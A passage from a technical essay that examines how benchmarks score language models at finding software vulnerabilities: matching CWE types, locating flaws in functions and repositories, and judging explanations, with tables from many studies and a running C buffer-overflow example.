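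Model B scores higher under the first rule, Model A scores higher under the second, and they tie under the third. The third rule gives Model B too much credit. CWE-416, Use After Free, means that the program uses memory it has already released, and the example never releases any. It gets credit only because it is also in the memory-safety category. A narrower category would be too strict. CWE-1218, Memory Buffer Errors, includes CWE-787 but not CWE-121, so using it would exclude one of the best answers.

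Some researchers instead merge related types before scoring. For its tests on whole projects in C, *VulnLLM-R* changes CWE-787 and CWE-125 (Out-of-bounds Read) to their parent, CWE-119, and changes double free (CWE-415) to use after free. This removes arguments about which level is right and reduces seven types to four. However, a model that mistook the example's write for a read would then be marked correct.

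The evaluator must also decide how to score a response that names more than one type. The sample response in the first section gave "CWE-120, CWE-787". It would fail if only an exact match on the first answer counted, and pass if a match on either answer counted. Scored as a list, it would lose precision but not recall. *VulnLLM-R* avoids the problem by telling the model to give only the most probable type. In the example, the model would have to choose between two correct answers.

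### Three ways to ask for the type

An open question requires the model to choose from the whole catalogue of more than 900 weaknesses. This format is the closest to reviewing unfamiliar code, and a lucky guess is unlikely unless the model favours common types. It is also the most likely to produce correct answers that don't match the answer key.

Giving a model a list of weakness types narrows its choice. In the 2025 conference paper *Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?*, Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues supplied a list after models in early tests gave inconsistent CWE numbers for the same code. They gave three models 800 vulnerable C and C++ functions from BigVul, 100 for each of eight types, and 100 safe ones. The prompt listed the eight types, and the model had to choose the best match or say that there was no vulnerability. A program that always chose the same type would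 be right for 12.5% of the vulnerable functions.

The models never gave a number outside the list, but its entries still overlapped. The list included CWE-20, CWE-119 and CWE-787, which all describe the running example, and left out CWE-120 and CWE-121, which MITRE now suggests considering first. None of the three models answered CWE-787 for any sample, even when it was the correct answer, and Llama 3 chose CWE-20 and CWE-119 far too often whatever the true type. Lopes and colleagues suggest that models have seen too few examples of CWE-787 or confuse it with related types. Confusion seems likelier, since out-of-bounds writes are among the most common flaws in C. Accepting a parent or child of the correct type would probably have raised Llama 3's score, because CWE-119 would then have counted as correct for the samples labelled CWE-787 and CWE-125.

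A question about one named weakness asks for no type at all, because the prompt supplies it. Only the verdict remains to score. In the kernel tests by Zibaeirad and Vieira, naming the weakness mostly changed how often models answered "vulnerable". Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, found a more useful effect in an 8-billion-parameter detector that they trained to check code for a given weakness. These are averages over four benchmarks:

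| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the weakness type | 54.0% | 78.8% | 64.0% |
| With the weakness type | 59.4% | 81.2% | 67.9% |

Precision and recall rose together, so the detector did not simply flag more code. Wu and colleagues describe the change as turning an open search into a check for one specific problem. The hint is legitimate for their purpose, grading code that other models write for tasks designed to provoke a known weakness. Someone reviewing an ordinary program does not know the type of weakness in advance and would have to ask about each one in turn, with another chance of a false alarm each time.

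### Letting the model write its own list

*VulnLLM-R* tries to get the benefit of a short list without taking it from the answer key. The model has 7 billion parameters and learned from the written reasoning of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When it examines code, it works in two steps:

1. The system asks the model about the code four times. Each time, it cuts off the reasoning at a fixed length and makes the model answer. The different CWE numbers in the answers, between two and five of them, become the list of candidates.
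2. The system adds the list to the prompt and asks again. The model now decides only whether the code has one of the listed weaknesses.

The published prompt allows one type per answer, so four answers should produce at most four candidates. The paper does not explain where a fifth comes from, or how the list reaches two candidates when all four answers agree.

The paper argues that a narrower question helps the model reason more accurately but takes more time. It does not measure the gain in accuracy. It says it will test how the number of first-step queries affects the results, but the appendix that should contain this test compares only different base models and sizes. The closest experiment takes a majority vote over 1, 4, 8 or 16 answers, and voting brought little or no consistent improvement. This result is weak evidence about the list, because the list keeps minority answers that a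 vote would discard.

The complete system beat its two teacher models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at identifying the correct weakness types in Python, C/C++ and Java, but this result combines the effects of training and the candidate list. The scores also vary between the paper's tables, with the same model getting an F1 of 0.737 on C in one and 0.601 on C/C++ in another. Differences of that size would make it hard to detect a gain of a few points from the list.

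The evidence is better for training the model to reason. In Python, *VulnLLM-R* had an F1 of 0.719 on weakness types missing from its training data and 0.723 on all types. A version trained to answer without reasoning scored 0.797 on all types but only 0.497 on the missing ones. Testing only on familiar types would therefore have favoured the model that was worse at naming new ones.

The main danger of the two-step method is that the first step may leave out the true weakness. In the running example, the four short answers might be CWE-121, CWE-120, CWE-121 and CWE-119. Without CWE-787 on the list, the second step could not produce an exact match, but the loss would be small because the other entries are fair descriptions. If the first step had suggested only a memory leak and a null pointer dereference, the correct answer in the second step would be that neither is present, and the model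 would call vulnerable code safe.

More queries reduce this risk only if the answers vary. Suppose each short answer names the true type half the time, independently of the others. At least one of the four then includes it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴ = 94%

If each answer is right only 17% of the time, the probability that at least one of four independent answers is right falls to 53%. If the model makes the same mistake every time, four answers are no better than one. The models that Lopes and colleagues tested would probably have left CWE-787 off every list. An evaluator can check for this by measuring how often the list contains the key, since a final answer chosen from the list can't match the key more often than that.

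### Several weaknesses in one file

Real files can have several flaws, so some benchmarks require models to identify all of them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,000 source files in each of four languages (C, C++, Python and JavaScript), each 7,500 to 10,000 tokens long. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose which of MITRE's 2024 Top 25 weaknesses could plausibly fit in each file, then rewrote the file to include one, three, five or nine of them. The tested models received the code and the definitions of all 25 types, and had to return every type they found.

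Pushkar and colleagues score each list by precision, recall and F1. Because F1 includes precision, listing every type is a poor strategy. Suppose a file contains three of the 25 types. A model that lists all 25 has perfect recall but a precision of 3/25, or 0.12, and an F1 of 0.21. A model that lists only one of the three has an F1 of 0.50.

That protection shrinks as the number of weaknesses in a file rises. For a file with nine, listing all 25 types without reading the code gives a precision of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.53. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B did worse on the C files with nine weaknesses, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.25.

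Pushkar and colleagues also report the exact-file score, the share of files for which the model's list matches the key completely. Listing everything scores zero on this measure. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on C, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Weaknesses per file | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact-file score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 33.6% |
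| 5 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 16.2% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 5.1% |

In the paper's table, Llama's exact-file score falls from 94.4% on files with one weakness to 5.1% on files with many. The paper's text gives this fall as 30–40%, which instead matches the drop in F1 of about a third.

The exact-file score would have fallen somewhat even if Llama had found each weakness as reliably as before. If it had kept finding 94% of the weaknesses, independently of one another, it would have listed all nine correctly in only about 60% of files. Llama's recall halved, which is better evidence of a real decline, because recall would stay the same if the model still found each flaw as easily. A separate measure of the error in the number of types shows that its lists for the files with nine weaknesses were almost five types short on average.

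The decline may partly come from the way the files were made. Pushkar and colleagues describe three stages, none of which includes a check that each weakness was inserted, and nine are harder to insert than one. If Qwen2.5-32B left one out, the answer key would still include it, and a model would lose recall for correctly not reporting it. Python is also an exception to the trend, with Llama's recall rising from 51% with one weakness to 59% with nine. Mistral's results are identical for Python and C in every column, probably because of a copying error.

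The near-perfect precision is also surprising, because models often flag safe code in other benchmarks. The results by language cover only files with at least one weakness, so they include no false positive rate for clean files. A model that tends to report too much has fewer chances to be wrong when every file has at least one flaw and the prompt asks for all of them.

When the answer is a list, looser matching also needs a rule that credits each real flaw only once. Otherwise, a model could report CWE-787, CWE-121, CWE-120 and CWE-119 for the example's single overflow, and a parent-or-child rule would count four correct findings. The list format can also undercount flaws. Pushkar and colleagues ask for unique types, so two separate overflows in one file would count as one answer, and a model that found only one of them would get full marks.

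### A right verdict with the wrong type

Lopes and colleagues scored the verdict and the type separately. The gap between the two was very large:

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 97.4% | 75% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.9% | 72% | 16.2% |
| Codestral | 83.2% | 58% | 16.9% |

Llama had the highest recall but the lowest accuracy on types. All three models named the right type only slightly more often than the 12.5% expected from always giving the same answer. Their high rates of flagging safe functions help explain this, because a model that flags most code will often be right about a vulnerable function without having found its flaw.

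BigVul's many wrong labels make the gap look worse than it is. A good share of the 800 functions may contain no flaw or carry the wrong CWE number. But wrong labels do not explain why Llama favored two broad types, which suggests that it often chose a general type without identifying the flaw.

Newer models with access to a whole repository show the same gap, though it is smaller. For example, Sun and Meng's DREA described the wrong flaw in more than half of the cases it correctly judged vulnerable. The judge model compared explanations instead of CWE numbers, so overlapping CWE entries cannot account for the gap.

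A model may understand the code and still give the wrong CWE number. For the running example, CWE-121 fits at least as well as the number in the answer key, and CWE-20 describes the missing check. But nothing in the program supports CWE-416, use after free, so a model that gives that number probably reached its correct verdict by luck. In a larger program, it might instead have found a second flaw that nobody has recorded, and only its explanation could show which had happened.

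A model can give the correct CWE number without understanding the code. For example, a model that answers CWE-787 whenever it sees `strcpy` in C code would match the answer key for the vulnerable program, but it would give the same answer for the patched one, where the length check makes the copy safe.

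## Locating the flaw in a function, file or repository

A model can get a verdict or a CWE number right by luck, but a location is harder to guess. A model that calls the running example vulnerable because of a memory leak that isn't there will probably point to the wrong line. Many flaws have more than one reasonable location, though. Benchmarks also differ widely in how much of the search they leave to the model.

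### Patch site and trigger site

The patch site is the code that the fix changes. The trigger site is the code where the unsafe operation happens. In the running example, the patch site is in `handle_request`, where the developer added the length check. The trigger site is line 6 of `store_name`, where `strcpy` writes past the end of `buf`.

*On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines patch statements as those that the fix adds, deletes or modifies, and a triggering statement as the first one on an execution path that puts the program into an incorrect state. Among 769 C and C++ vulnerabilities, 24.3% had the patch and trigger in different functions. In those cases, the path between them ran through 2.8 functions on average, counting both ends, compared with two in the running example.

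*AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) traces CVE-2014-9659, a flaw in the FreeType font library, from a missing bounds check in one function, through a second function, to an unsafe read in a third function in another file. Someone who looked only at the patched function would not see the read.

Some flaws have no obvious trigger. A memory leak comes from something the program fails to do, so Li and colleagues mark the function's return statement or last line as the trigger. Annotators can also disagree about the trigger when a program miscalculates a size and later writes too much data. Zibaeirad and colleagues choose the calculation, while others would choose the write.

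The chosen site and the tolerance around it determine which answers get credit. The table shows the marks for three answers about the vulnerable version, assuming the same file also has an unrelated logging function at line 60.

| Answer | Function the fix changed | Exact trigger statement | Within five lines of the trigger | Correct file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `handle_request`, line 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
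| `store_name`, line 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logging function, line 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Line 11 and line 6 would both help a developer, but each fails one of the strict rules. The five-line rule accepts both only because the example is so short. The file rule also accepts both, along with an answer unrelated to the flaw.

Priyanshu and colleagues favour the patch site because a defender needs to know what to change, and because a program can extract it from the fix automatically. But the patch site depends on where the developer chose to put the fix. The trigger site depends less on that choice, but someone has to trace the path to find it.

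A lenient scoring rule can also hide a failure to find the trigger. AutoTrace, a system that combines language models with program analysis, receives the commit that fixed a flaw and searches for the statement that triggers it. It found the exact statement in 75.0% of 744 vulnerabilities. A simpler language-model system, tested on 593 of them, found it in only 37.8% but named a correct function in 87.5%. The function-level score counts either the trigger's function or the patched function as correct, and the patched function is visible in the commit. AutoTrace's exact-statement score falls from 78.0% when the patch and trigger are in the same function to 56.6% when the path between them spans three functions.

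### How much the question gives away

JitVul and DREA let a model read a whole repository, but they still tell it which function to judge. Other formats give away more or less than that. For the running example, they would reveal the following:

| What the model receives | What this reveals |
|---|---|
| The function `handle_request` | The patch site |
| The functions on the crash path, with the fixed one marked | The patch site and the path to the trigger site |
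| The commit that fixed the flaw | The patch site and the missing check |
| The repository and the published advisory | The kind of flaw and perhaps the feature it affects |
| The repository and the description of CWE-787 | The kind of flaw |
| The repository alone | Nothing |

Some samples in *VulnLLM-R* come from ARVO, a collection of real vulnerabilities with inputs that trigger them. The researchers ran each input and took every function in the stack trace, the list of calls in progress when the program crashed. They added the functions that the fix changed, and the prompt marks these as the targets to judge and the others as context. If a long name crashed the example, the model would receive both functions, with `handle_request` as the target. It would still have to connect the missing check with the copy, but it would not have to search for either function.

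*VulnLLM-R* also tests models on whole projects, where an agent judges every function that outside input can reach. A vulnerability counts as found if the model flags at least one function that the official patch changed, so a model can raise its score by flagging more functions. In the FreeRDP project, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions (55%) as vulnerable. Flagging 55% of functions at random would catch a flaw with one patched function 55% of the time, and a flaw with two patched functions about 80% of the time. A detection rate from this test therefore means little without the number of false alarms, which *VulnLLM-R* does report.

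### Naming the vulnerable statements

*SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can locate the flaw inside a given function. It has 25,440 C and C++ functions from 5,867 CVEs, and 10,998 of them are vulnerable. It labels statements instead of lines because a C statement often spans several lines, and a single line may be a meaningless fragment. The labels come from the statements that the fix deleted or added. The running example would fit this method poorly because its fix only adds lines, so the vulnerable version of `handle_request` has no changed statement for a model to name.

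Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on 300 functions and marked the answers by hand. A correct answer had to name the vulnerable statements and give the right reason. It could include up to two unrelated statements, and if the fix repaired the same flaw in several places, naming one was enough. The markers also accepted an answer that named only the statement where the damage happens, even if the fix changed a different one.

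| Model | Function-level F1 | Statement precision | Statement recall | Statement F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 15.4% | 53.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 14.5% | 49.2% | 22.4% |
| Codestral 22B | 46.6% | 12.9% | 18.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 35.2% | 12.1% | 15.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 45.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 7.1% |

The models score poorly even at the function level. About 120 of the 300 functions are vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would get an F1 of about 57%, higher than any of the five models did.

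The statement-level scores are probably too high. The percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are consistent with 119 vulnerable functions, of which the model flagged 90 and located the flaw correctly in 33. Under the paper's rule, a function flagged for the wrong reason counts as a miss at statement level, so recall would be 33/119, or 28%. The published recall of 53.2% equals 33/62, which leaves out the 57 functions flagged for the wrong reason. Including them lowers the F1 from 23.8% to about 20%. The figures for the other four models fit the same pattern.

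Only 37% of Claude's correct verdicts came with the right location and reason. The vulnerable functions that Claude flagged had a median length of 33 lines, and those it missed had a median of 71. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed since.

### Searching a whole repository

Priyanshu and colleagues' VLoc Bench tests whether a model can find the vulnerable files in a repository without being given a function to start from. Its 500 tasks come from 290 repositories and cover 147 CWE types. Each task is built from a GitHub security advisory that links a weakness type to the commit that fixed it. The model receives the repository as it stood just before the fix, the general CWE description, and read-only commands for listing, searching and reading files. It does not see the advisory or the CVE identifier, and it may use up to 15 commands before answering.

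The answer key lists every implementation file that the fix changed, but excludes tests, documentation and configuration. The median key has three files, and 14.8% of keys have ten or more.

Suppose the key has three files and the model returns two, of which one is correct. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3, so:

File F1 = 2 × (1/2) × (1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.40

Priyanshu and colleagues calculate F1 for each of the 500 tasks, scoring a task zero if the model returns no file, and then average the results. This average therefore differs from the F1 of the average precision and recall. GPT-5.5's average precision of 0.310 and recall of 0.221 would give an F1 of 0.258, but its actual score is 0.229.

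In a second phase, the model receives the repository after the fix, with the same description and the same 15 commands. The right response is to report no file. These are the results for eight of the 27 models and four conventional scanners in the test:

| System | File F1 | Precision | Recall | Patched repositories with no file reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 0.229 | 0.310 | 0.221 | 27.9% |
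| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 0.298 | 0.219 | 3.4% |
| Antares-1B | 0.209 | 0.268 | 0.221 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.153 | 32.9% |
| Semgrep, a conventional scanner | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.155 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 74.3% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100.0% |

The best File F1 was 0.229. GPT-5.5 returned exactly the right files in 10.0% of tasks, at least one right file in another 26%, and only wrong files in about 48%. It ran out of commands in most of the remaining tasks. In 38.4% of tasks, none of the 27 models named a single correct file.

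The same systems can rank in opposite orders in the two phases. Granite-4.0-1B has a perfect score on patched repositories because it never reported anything. Running out of commands also counts as a correct response in that phase, so a high score there can reflect an unfinished search as well as good judgement.

Results for the Antares models show why the second phase is needed. Cisco researchers, several of whom also built VLoc Bench, trained these small models to locate vulnerabilities. *Antares* (2026), the paper that introduces the models, tests them only on the first phase, where a 3-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-5.5. In the second phase, the same model reported files in about 97% of repositories where the known flaw was gone.

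Average F1 across all models fell from 0.598 for the 20 repositories smaller than 100 KB to 0.058 for the 223 larger than 10 MB. Fifteen commands can cover only a small part of a large repository. GLM-5.2 reached the limit without answering in 28.6% of tasks, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 66.2%. The scores therefore measure how well a model searches under a tight limit. A longer search might raise them considerably, at least for models that often reached the limit.

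The question may also be too vague in some tasks. The second most common type in the benchmark, with 45 tasks, is CWE-20 (Improper Input Validation), a broad class that MITRE discourages using to label real flaws. A large project may have many places with weak validation, but the answer key contains only the one that somebody reported and fixed. The key can also list too many files, because developers sometimes change other files in the same commit as the fix.

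Some scores may reflect refusals or caution as well as ability. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest this for GPT-5, which did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini. They left out Claude models because a full run would have cost more than $600.

### Finding both ends of the path

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, require the route that an attack takes as well as the place where it does damage. Their benchmark has 184 GitHub advisories from 23 popular repositories, published between November 2025 and April 2026. Each of its 408 entries has three parts:

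- **Entry point:** the code that outside input reaches first, such as line 10 of the example, where `handle_request` receives `name`.
- **Critical operation:** the place where the flaw takes effect, such as the copy on line 6, or a missing security check.
- **Trace:** the ordered steps between them, here the call on line 11.

In the end-to-end task, an agent receives the repository and the advisory's title and description, which roughly describe the flaw, and has to find it in the code. An entry counts as found if both ends are in the right files and within five lines of the reference. In the running example, the two ends are on lines 10 and 6, so an agent could swap them and still pass. In real projects, the ends are usually much further apart.

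Three subtasks supply parts of the answer to show which step goes wrong. Ji and colleagues tested three models, each in three agent programs, on the 46 hardest entries, which come from 31 advisories and have traces of at least nine steps. These are the best results:

| Task | What the agent receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | Advisory title and description | 22.6% of advisories, 15.2% of entries |
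| Find the entry point | Critical operation | 18.6% of entry points |
| Find the critical operation | Entry point | 30.2% of operations |
| Build the trace | Both ends | 36.4% similarity to the reference trace |

The similarity measure is based on how many steps must be added, removed or replaced to turn the agent's trace into the reference. Even when the agents were given both ends of the trace, at most 27% of the intermediate steps in any system's traces matched the reference.

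The test has only 31 advisories, so the rankings are uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best end-to-end result, finding 7 advisories in the OpenHands program, but it found 3 in Claude Code. The other combinations of model and program found between 2 and 5.

Ji and colleagues sorted 347 end-to-end failures by what the agent got right:

| Outcome | Failures |
|---|---|
| Neither end in the correct file | 93 (26.8%) |
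| Correct file for at least one end, but no correct line | 103 (29.7%) |
| Critical operation found, entry point missed | 80 (23.1%) |
| Entry point found, critical operation missed | 32 (9.2%) |
| No usable answer | 39 (11.2%) |

The agents found the dangerous operation but missed the entry point much more often than the reverse. In the example, that would mean spotting the `strcpy` without working out that an outsider controls `name`. This matters because the copy is harmless if every caller checks the length.

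The end-to-end scores measure only recall, so listing extra entries doesn't lower an agent's score. The subtasks do measure precision, and it was low. At most 11% of the proposed entry points and 5% of the proposed critical operations matched the reference.

### Files, blocks and lines

How precisely models must locate a flaw also affects how they compare. In *VulContextBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 111 commits that introduced vulnerabilities and had them cite the code that proves each flaw. They scored the citations by file, by block (usually a function) and by the lines that the later fix changed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same F1 for files, 0.687 and 0.679. For blocks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.372 and Gemini 0.199, because Gemini cited much less of the relevant code.

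Li and colleagues also recorded which code each agent opened. Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86.3% of the relevant lines but cited 12.9% of them, while GPT-5.5 viewed 73.1% and cited 36.2%. A low location score based only on the final answer therefore doesn't show whether an agent never found the code or read it but did not identify it as relevant.

### Flaws that the answer key leaves out

The answer keys in these benchmarks list only flaws that someone has already reported, but a model that searches a whole repository may find others. Suppose a project contains ten real flaws and the key lists one. A model that reports five of the ten, including the listed one, gets a precision of 20% instead of 100%. If the five don't include the listed one, its precision is zero.

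VLoc Bench has this problem in both phases. In the first, reporting a real flaw in another file lowers precision. In the second, any reported file counts as a false positive, even if it has a real flaw that the fix did not address. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that findings outside the key may be valid, and they plan to check them by hand or by running code. GPT-5.5 reported a file in 72% of patched repositories, which is an upper limit on its false alarm rate until those checks are done.

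Nobody knows how many real flaws such answer keys omit, but a study of new findings suggests that the number could be large. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Echo, which ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three widely used projects. After Echo removed repeats, false positives and other unsuitable reports, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and the other 100 were each found by a single model. An answer key based on any one model's findings would have marked most of the others' reports as wrong.

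This does not mean that most unmatched reports are real, so someone still has to check each one. Echo discarded nearly three quarters of the 446 raw findings to reach the 121, although some of those it discarded were repeats of the same issue.

### Checking a report by running it or reading it

Running code can settle some cases without a complete answer key. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the program before the fix but not after it. In the running example, a 40-character name would overflow the buffer in the vulnerable version, and the patched version would reject it. The comparison shows that the input triggers the flaw that the fix removed, not an unrelated bug.

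CyberGym's check is reliable for the known flaw but unsuitable for new ones. If `name` could be a null pointer, sending one would crash both the old and patched versions, and the check would reject evidence of a real second flaw. An evaluator could accept any crash in the old version, but a crash alone does not show that an attacker could benefit from it.

Some flaws never cause a crash. A name of 16 characters overflows `buf` by one byte, but the program may not crash unless it runs with special memory checks. A missing permission check usually produces normal-looking behaviour. A crash shows where the program failed, which may be far from the patch site, so an input that triggers the crash does not prove that the model can locate the code to repair.

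Human reviewers can judge any type of flaw, but they are slow and may disagree about what counts. In Echo's study, GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Testing led to a rating of low. Echo also ran automated tests with working attacks on 55 findings that the models had rated high or critical, and the tests confirmed 31 at high severity. Some of the other 24 may have been real but less serious.

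Human review is now a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws on 8 October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the total had grown by nearly 9,000, but reviewers had checked only a few hundred more. They have confirmed 94.2% of the reports checked so far. If they started with the most convincing ones, the share of real flaws would be lower among the rest.

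The result can also depend on who reviews the reports. According to VulnCheck, the curl reports came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which leaves more of the validation to maintainers. The maintainers rejected more than half of the reports. A security firm mainly checks whether a flaw exists, while a maintainer may also decide whether it matters given how people use the software.

### Real discoveries and low benchmark scores

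Models find real flaws that people had missed. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude's findings across 25 projects led to fixes in OpenSSH, a tool for secure remote login. The much smaller VulnLLM-R model, working as an agent, found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular repositories. Outside counts probably miss some discoveries. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find with its models and fix in their own software.

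These discoveries are compatible with a File F1 of 0.229, partly because a real search can succeed by finding any flaw, while a benchmark usually requires a particular one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding each flaw in a project, independently of the others. On a benchmark with one listed flaw per project, it succeeds 20% of the time. In a project with ten flaws, the chance that it finds at least one is:

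1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 89%

It would find two on average and miss eight. Echo's results are consistent with this, since the other two models missed most of the issues that one model found. The count of confirmed flaws doesn't show how many the model missed, because nobody has a full list of the project's flaws.

Results also depend on search effort. Running GPT-5.5 on VLoc Bench cost about $0.28 per repository, while Echo spent about $303 on the Mythos search of three projects, or roughly $100 each. A larger budget lets a system follow more leads, repeat the search and discard reports that fail a check, so the final list can be mostly correct even if the model's first guesses are not.

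Differences in the task also explain much of the difference between benchmark scores. Anthropic's October post states that language models went from solving under 20% of CyberGym's tasks at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. CyberGym gives the model a description of the known flaw, often with a rough location, and a crash confirms that an input has worked. VLoc Bench gives only the type of weakness and no way to run the code. The two benchmarks were also run on different models, so the gap between 85% and 0.229 does not measure how much harder the search is.

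## Checking an explanation against the known cause

A model can name line 6 of the running example and still be wrong about what happens there. It might claim that `puts` prints memory the program has already released. Evaluators can catch such errors by writing down the known cause of each flaw and checking whether the model's explanation agrees with it. Correct explanations can be worded very differently, so the check has to compare meaning. Most researchers now use another language model, called an LLM judge, to do this.

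### Comparing the wording of two explanations

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, an early automatic test of models' explanations as well as their verdicts. It has 228 pieces of C and Python code: 48 hand-written samples covering eight CWE types, 30 samples from real CVEs of 2023, and 150 samples with altered code. It tests eight dimensions: consistency across runs, the model's randomness setting, the prompt, whether the reasoning matches the verdict, the type of weakness, the difficulty of the code, resistance to altered code, and real projects. Only one dimension is specifically about reasoning, but most of the others also include a reasoning score.

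Every sample has a reference explanation of about 100 words. Three security experts wrote 48 of them and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the first author then wrote the other 180. GPT-4 cuts each model's answer down to a 100-word summary, and the software compares the summary with the reference in three ways:

- **ROUGE** measures how many words and phrases the two texts share. A score above 0.34 counts as a match.
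- **Cosine similarity** compares the two texts after a language model has turned each into a list of numbers. A score above 0.84 counts as a match.
- **GPT-4** answers yes or no to whether the two explanations agree.

The explanation counts as correct if at least two of the three comparisons find a match.

Two explanations can share most of their words and still contradict each other. "strcpy can write past the end of buf" and "strcpy cannot write past the end of buf" have seven of their eight words in common, while "the program puts a long string into too small a space" describes the same flaw as the first but shares only "the" with it. Both text comparisons could therefore accept two contradictory explanations as a match and outvote GPT-4. On 50 explanations that the team checked by hand, GPT-4 judged 48 correctly and ROUGE 43, even though the team had chosen the ROUGE threshold on the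 same 50. In a check of 100 examples, two of the three methods agreed on a wrong result seven times. These results show no clear gain from the vote over GPT-4 alone, though the samples are too small to settle the question.

The models tested were from 2023 and included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 did best, getting 43 of the 48 hand-written samples right with its best prompts. Ullah and colleagues found that a model could reason correctly but reach the wrong verdict, or reason incorrectly but reach the right one. For example, one PaLM 2 model correctly observed that a function blocked semicolons but not other characters that let an attacker add commands, and then declared the code safe.

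In one set of altered samples, the team added a risky function such as `strcpy` or `strcat` but used it safely, much as the patched running example does. Over three prompts, this change turned 3 of GPT-4's 36 verdicts and 14 of its 36 explanations from right to wrong. A benchmark that scored only verdicts would have missed most of these new errors.

### Requiring the right cause

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, build the explanation into the score itself. They took 114 verified CVEs and tested ten models on the vulnerable and patched versions of each, 228 samples in all. Each model answered once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that also named the CWE type, which gives 4,560 responses. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the reference cause and marked it MATCH or MISMATCH. The mark then affects how the verdict counts:

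| Code | Model's verdict | Explanation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | MATCH | true positive |
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | MISMATCH | false negative |
| Vulnerable | safe | either | false negative |
| Patched | safe | either | true negative |
| Patched | vulnerable | MATCH | true negative |
| Patched | vulnerable | MISMATCH | false positive |

Here are three responses to the running example, all with the verdict "vulnerable":

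| Version | Explanation | Verdict-only score | Lu and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | `buf` leaks memory because the program never frees it | true positive | false negative |
| Patched | `strcpy` has no check of its own, although `handle_request` now rejects long names | false positive | true negative |
| Patched | A 40-character name overflows `buf` | false positive | false positive |

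If a model correctly labels code as vulnerable but blames a memory leak when the known flaw is an overflow, its answer loses the credit that a verdict-only benchmark would give it. This seems right, because a developer who acted on the answer would look for a missing `free` and leave the overflow in place.

The lenient treatment of patched code is harder to defend. A model can pass with the verdict "vulnerable", which is a false alarm for anyone who filters code by verdict. The argument for allowing this is that the unchecked `strcpy` is still a weakness, and a model that explains how the length check makes it harmless has understood the patch. But the rule also sets a lower bar for patched code, where either a correct verdict or a matching explanation is enough, than for vulnerable code, where both are required. A model that called the patched program safe because `strcpy` never writes more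 than 16 bytes would get full marks even though that reason is false.

Accepting a "vulnerable" verdict on patched code makes little difference. GPT-5 marked 1,714 of the 4,560 explanations as matches, and 1,669 of those came with the right verdict, so at most 45 responses, or 1%, could have gained from this leniency. Counting them in a separate category would have avoided the problem.

### Correct verdicts that rest on the wrong cause

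Of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with an explanation that did not match the known cause. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the CWE type. Both figures include correct "safe" verdicts with a wrong reason, which the scoring rule still counts as true negatives. Overall, 51% of verdicts were correct with the basic prompt and 54% with the CWE type, close to chance.

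Naming the vulnerability type may help partly because it supplies some of what the judge checks for. A model told to look for CWE-787 can write that the code lacks a bounds check, which is close to the reference for many overflows. But the gain varied a lot by type. The share of all explanations that failed to match fell only from 62% to 61% for out-of-bounds writes, but from 73% to 52% for null pointer dereferences. These figures come from only 16 and 10 CVEs, respectively.

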